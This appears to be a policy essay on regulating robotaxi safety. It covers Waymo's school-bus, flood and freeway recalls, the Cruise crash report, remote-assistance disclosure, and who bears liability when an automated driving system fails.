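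Delay is a more serious objection. Suppose an approval process held back four million robotaxi miles a week for six months, and people drove those 104 million miles instead. Based on Waymo's crash figures, there would be about 320 more injury crashes. But this estimate assumes the robotaxis would be as safe as Waymo's. Requiring a new company to get approval might prevent injuries or cause them, and nobody can tell which without the kind of evidence an assessor would ask for.

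Regulators could let companies with good records expand while they examine the others more closely, but this would favour Waymo, as would the cost of assessment. If a review cost $20 million, for example, a company driving 200 million miles a year would pay 10 cents a mile, while one driving two million would pay $10. Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis*, warn that economies of scale and network effects may already leave the market to a few companies, and want regulators to keep entry open. They also point out that new rules become harder to impose once an industry is popular and entrenched. These points favour starting early with requirements that grow with fleet size, so that a company with 20 cars does not need the same review as one with 2,000.

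### Federal and California rules

NHTSA's planned driving tests would set a common minimum for performance on the road, which UL 4600 lacks. The agency plans to seek public comment on which driving skills to test and how. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants requirements objective enough that manufacturers can be certain whether their vehicles meet them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Rulemaking is generally NHTSA's slowest tool, as Smith and Wansley note, so the 2028 target could slip.

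The tests would meet only part of Yoshida's demand. Unless NHTSA departs from its usual self-certification, each company would run the tests itself and certify that it had passed. Companies could also train their software for the published tests. Knowing the test in advance hardly matters for brakes, because a car that stops within the required distance on a track will also do so on a similar road. But driving software that stops for the test bus may still miss a bus with different lights. The tests would therefore work best alongside a safety case and with some variations that companies do not know in advance.

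Other federal measures would not require robotaxis to be assessed either. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary framework for evaluation and oversight, which a company with a weak safety case could decline to join. UL Standards & Engagement explains that the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to make a safety case that their automated vehicles are at least as safe as conventional ones. The bill covers commercial trucks in interstate commerce, not robotaxis.

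California goes further than the federal rules by requiring permits for testing and for commercial service, but these permits have not guaranteed independent scrutiny of driving. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), found that applicants chose the conditions their vehicles would operate in and certified for themselves that the vehicles could do so safely. It also found that neither the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nor its Public Utilities Commission had set minimum standards for safety performance. The DMV changed its AV rules in 2026, so these findings describe the earlier system.

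SFCTA proposed five stages, from testing with a safety driver to unrestricted driverless service. A company would start with limits on fleet size, area, hours, speed and weather, and would earn fewer restrictions by meeting targets over a set number of miles. If its performance worsened, the regulator could move it back a stage. This answers much of the objection about delay, because robotaxis could carry passengers while the evidence accumulated. However, SFCTA's numerical targets are only placeholders, and it had to test the scheme on invented data because companies did not have to report enough real data. The scheme also counts disengagements, which would again reward a company for telling its safety drivers to intervene late.

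## Disclosure and accountability when a driving system fails

Yoshida and Koopman want a company to disclose why an incident happened, what it is changing in response, and whether the change is working, which it should track on a public dashboard. They contrast this with the usual statement that "safety is our top priority", which covers none of these.

Koopman's solo essay *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* argues that the slogan cannot be true either. Few passengers would pay $1,000 for a robotaxi ride that is marginally safer than a $20 trip with a human driver, and no chief executive would bankrupt a company to improve safety. Koopman would have companies regularly publish safety results for each group of people their vehicles affect. These results would cover more than the dashboard does, because they would include avoidable traffic violations that never made the news.

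### The Austin school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo explained this in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

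In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after an incident in Georgia. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations from the preceding weeks.

The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes that school year. According to The Robot Report, the district said five of them happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. In one case a student was still in the road. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and said its updated cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. On 10 December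 it filed a recall of 3,067 cars, which required no further changes to them because Waymo had finished installing the remedy, a software update, in November.

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

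The cause appears to differ from the one in the recall. The November fix was meant to stop cars from moving off to clear the way, but this car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. The fix could therefore have worked as Waymo described and still not have prevented this incident. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another pass in Austin on 25 March.

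In November 2026 NHTSA began a formal review of whether the recall had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and passing a school bus illegally does not always lead to a citation, as it did not in the first known case.

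School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey estimate that human drivers illegally passed school buses 39.3 million times in a year, so Waymo may well be right that its cars do better. To check, an outsider would need to know how many stopped buses the cars meet and how many they pass, before and after each update. Waymo's recall filing gives neither number. It clearly explains the cause and the change, which meets the first two parts of Yoshida and Koopman's standard but not the third.

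### Floods and freeway closures

In June 2026 Koopman and Yoshida wrote that each Waymo recall had followed a quick fix that failed. The school-bus record supports them, but the flood recall supports them less. On 20 April an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and four days later it decided on a recall. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), lists one event and no earlier fix. Waymo also had no permanent remedy to report, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing one.

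The freeway record fits the claim much better. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six Waymos that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new measures in place. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software, then began returning to freeways on 25 June.

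The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more within days of a software update on 6 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

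Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, and called the recalls standard steps in its safety approach. But the company had twice returned its cars to freeways after announcing improvements, and both times they drove into closed lanes again. The events since June have strengthened Koopman and Yoshida's criticism.

### What companies must report and what they can withhold

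An incomplete report can hide the most important part of an incident. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi braked but still ran over a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Its software did not detect that the pedestrian was trapped underneath, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Bauranov writes in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that Cruise then submitted a crash report that left out the dragging.

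With the dragging left out, the report described only a crash that another driver had started and the robotaxi had tried to avoid. Regulators had to know about the dragging to see a separate and dangerous fault in what the car did after a collision. A crash count would have recorded one crash whether or not the dragging was disclosed. Cruise lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut the company down. Eight months after the dragging, a Waymo hit a metal barrier and pushed it along while trying to pull over, scraping five parked cars.

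Federal rules still leave a good deal to the companies:

| Information | Must companies report it to NHTSA? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Certain crashes | Yes | Basic data, and a narrative unless the company has it withheld |
| Miles driven | No | Waymo's figures, which it volunteers |
| Near misses and violations without a crash | Not routinely | Whatever police, cameras and school districts record |
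| Safety defects | Yes, in a recall filing | The company's account of the defect and remedy |
| Requests for remote help | Not routinely | No figures on how often cars ask |

Bauranov notes that Tesla's crash narratives in the NHTSA database are redacted. Waymo and Zoox say they do not ask NHTSA to keep theirs confidential. The IIHS researchers found much more widespread redaction, but their records ended in 2024, so practice may have changed.

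Bauranov wants companies to report near misses, sensor failures and remote takeovers as well. Under the proposal, when one company found a dangerous fault, NHTSA could order the others to test for it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with airlines. But aviation also keeps some reports confidential. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses without fear of punishment, and investigators learn things that people might otherwise hide. If companies had to put every near miss on a public dashboard, their staff might record fewer. It would probably work better to make reports on serious incidents public and keep reports on near misses confidential.

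The dispute over remote help became public in February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven AV companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, answered only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility said that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could be misleading.

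In its reply, Waymo called the frequency of assistance requests a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority of them before a person answers. It also said that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles that drives more than 4 million miles and makes more than 400,000 paid trips each week.

Those figures are consistent with very different frequencies. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and they worked without pause, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or one every 2.8 miles. At about ten miles of driving per paid trip, that would be three or four answers a trip. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would give one answer every 28 miles, or about one every three trips.

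Waymo reasonably argues that the raw number of help requests reveals little about safety. As with disengagements, a ranking would also reward the wrong thing, in this case fewer requests for help. It would be more useful to know how often cars act on wrong answers from assistants. Markey asked about crashes and near misses in which remote help had played a part, and Waymo withheld that information too. In its letter, dated five weeks after the January incident in Austin, Waymo also said that its software can reject an assistant's suggestions. Two weeks after the letter, the NTSB disclosed the assistant's mistake in Austin. Waymo may have had a legal reason for not disclosing it, since the NTSB limits what parties to an investigation can release, but the public still had to learn of the error from an outside investigator.

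Markey's report also criticises Waymo for having about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Signals take a median of 250 milliseconds to reach them, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. But the assistant who made the mistake in Austin was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented it.

### Who answers for a failure

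In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question: Who's Driving?*, Yoshida describes a Tesla robotaxi that got stuck in an Austin construction zone and took about four minutes to get out with remote help. The passenger could hear a support worker but, Yoshida objects, nobody outside the company knew who was driving. Gallun, the attorney whom Yoshida interviewed, separates three kinds of remote work:

- **Driving** means performing the driving task itself, including steering, braking and watching the road.
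- **Assistance** means giving the automated system information or advice while it does the driving.
- **Monitoring** means watching a feed and waiting for alerts. The industry's standard definitions do not treat this as a separate role.

The line between assisting and driving is blurry in practice. Under those definitions, a person who confirms that an object in the road is an empty bag is assisting. But the definitions also count watching the road as part of driving, and telling a car whether a bus has its lights on comes close to watching the road. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the car remains "in charge".

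Koopman's scheme has six human roles: operation, supervision, decision, response, standby and maintenance. A person can perform each one on site or remotely. Koopman's example of a remote decision, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, is whether a robotaxi may pass a stopped school bus. The assistant in Michigan was making that kind of decision, without touching any controls. Tesla also lets its staff operate the car remotely, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort. Koopman and Yoshida report three Tesla crashes with a remote operator driving. Koopman's scheme is more useful than a single line between driving and assisting because it makes clear which person could have prevented a given failure.

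If the Waymo in Austin had hit a child, the family's legal claim would have depended on who the law considered the operator. If a person had been driving, the family could have sued for negligence, and the court would have asked whether a reasonable driver would have passed the bus. When the law names the automated system as the operator, as Gallun says it does in Texas, the family would instead have to bring a product liability claim and show that the product was defective, perhaps because the software should have recognised the signals itself or rejected the assistant's answer. Koopman told Yoshida that such cases are too expensive and unlikely to end well for individual victims.

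The family could also blame the assistant. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence, but Gallun says that laws naming the system as the driver leave the legal status of remote assistance unclear. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines work through contractors, which adds another party to the dispute. The family would almost certainly sue Waymo anyway because it can afford to pay, so the main uncertainty is what they would have to prove.

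Koopman proposes giving computer drivers the same duty of care as human drivers. Gallun warns that courts have no settled definition of "reasonable automated driving", but the human standard would often provide one. A careful person does not drive past a school bus's extended stop arm, and a court could establish that without analyzing the software. The standard would work less well where a machine ought to do better than people, for example by using its sensors to detect a pedestrian in the dark.

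Yoshida and Koopman also object when companies say that the computer is "responsible" for safety, "as if a computer can be 'responsible' for anything". An engineer who says that the software is responsible for braking may mean only that it does the braking. The companies' letters often use the word in this harmless sense. But moral responsibility means having to answer for a choice, and a computer cannot feel blame, pay damages or apologise to a victim. Even if legislators made the computer an "operator" on paper, people would still have designed it, approved its release and profited from it. The objection therefore succeeds against any company that uses the engineer's sense of the word to avoid a question about moral responsibility.

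### Why edge cases persist

More training will not eliminate these questions, because a machine-learning system is most reliable in situations that resemble its training examples, and cars keep meeting situations that do not. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation and a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles on average. After 270 million miles, the chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind is e^(−2.7), or about 7%, so roughly 670 kinds would still be new to it. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet about 27 of them in the next week. Real roads are harder still, because construction, new vehicles and new kinds of signs keep creating more unusual situations.

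Yoshida and Koopman call edge cases a "forever problem". They say that a car doesn't need training for every one, provided that it recognises when it can't handle a situation, reaches temporary safety and gets competent help. But a trained system can be confident and wrong, so a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not request help. In Austin in January, the car did request help, but the human assistance failed.

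The original school-bus fault fits this account less well. A stopped school bus is a routine sight, and Waymo says the fault appeared only with the August update. Better handling of edge cases would not have prevented it, but testing the update against ordinary school buses might have.

### Remote help and the San Francisco blackout

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends remote help as normal and sensible, comparing it to taxi drivers radioing their dispatchers. Miller argues that a car that requests help in uncertain situations is safer than one that guesses or freezes in the road, and notes that Waymo described its system publicly in 2024. The two sides differ less than the headlines suggest, since Yoshida and Koopman also accept remote help and Miller agrees with them that the industry should talk about it more openly.

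Waymo also publishes more than its rivals. It volunteered its mileage and answered Markey's questions about staffing and signal delays, while Tesla and Aurora gave no delay figures. The industry is secretive, so being its most open company is a modest achievement, but critics can examine Waymo in such detail partly because it discloses more.

The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested the system on a larger scale. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights that day. It also says the cars sometimes asked assistants to confirm what to do, and that a surge of these requests caused delays. School Bus Fleet reported that hundreds of robotaxis stalled and that some blocked emergency vehicles.

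The city's emergency managers later gave their own account, which Koopman and Yoshida summarised. The city called Waymo 31 times, and one dispatcher spent nearly an hour on hold. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance and blocked fire trucks, including one on its way to the electrical substation where the blackout had started.

Both accounts can be true. If 7,000 crossings had succeeded and 300 cars had stalled, the success rate would have been about 96%, but 300 vehicles would still have been left in the road. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark intersections, but they don't all wait for the same small group of people to answer. If 700 cars requested help at once from 70 assistants, each assistant would have ten requests. At 30 seconds per request, the last car would wait five minutes, and every car stuck behind it could add to the queue. An average from ordinary days would not reveal this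 weakness.

Waymo has since tried to improve coordination, and it gave the city an embedded contact for July 4, 2026. Koopman and Yoshida report that problems continued. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo.
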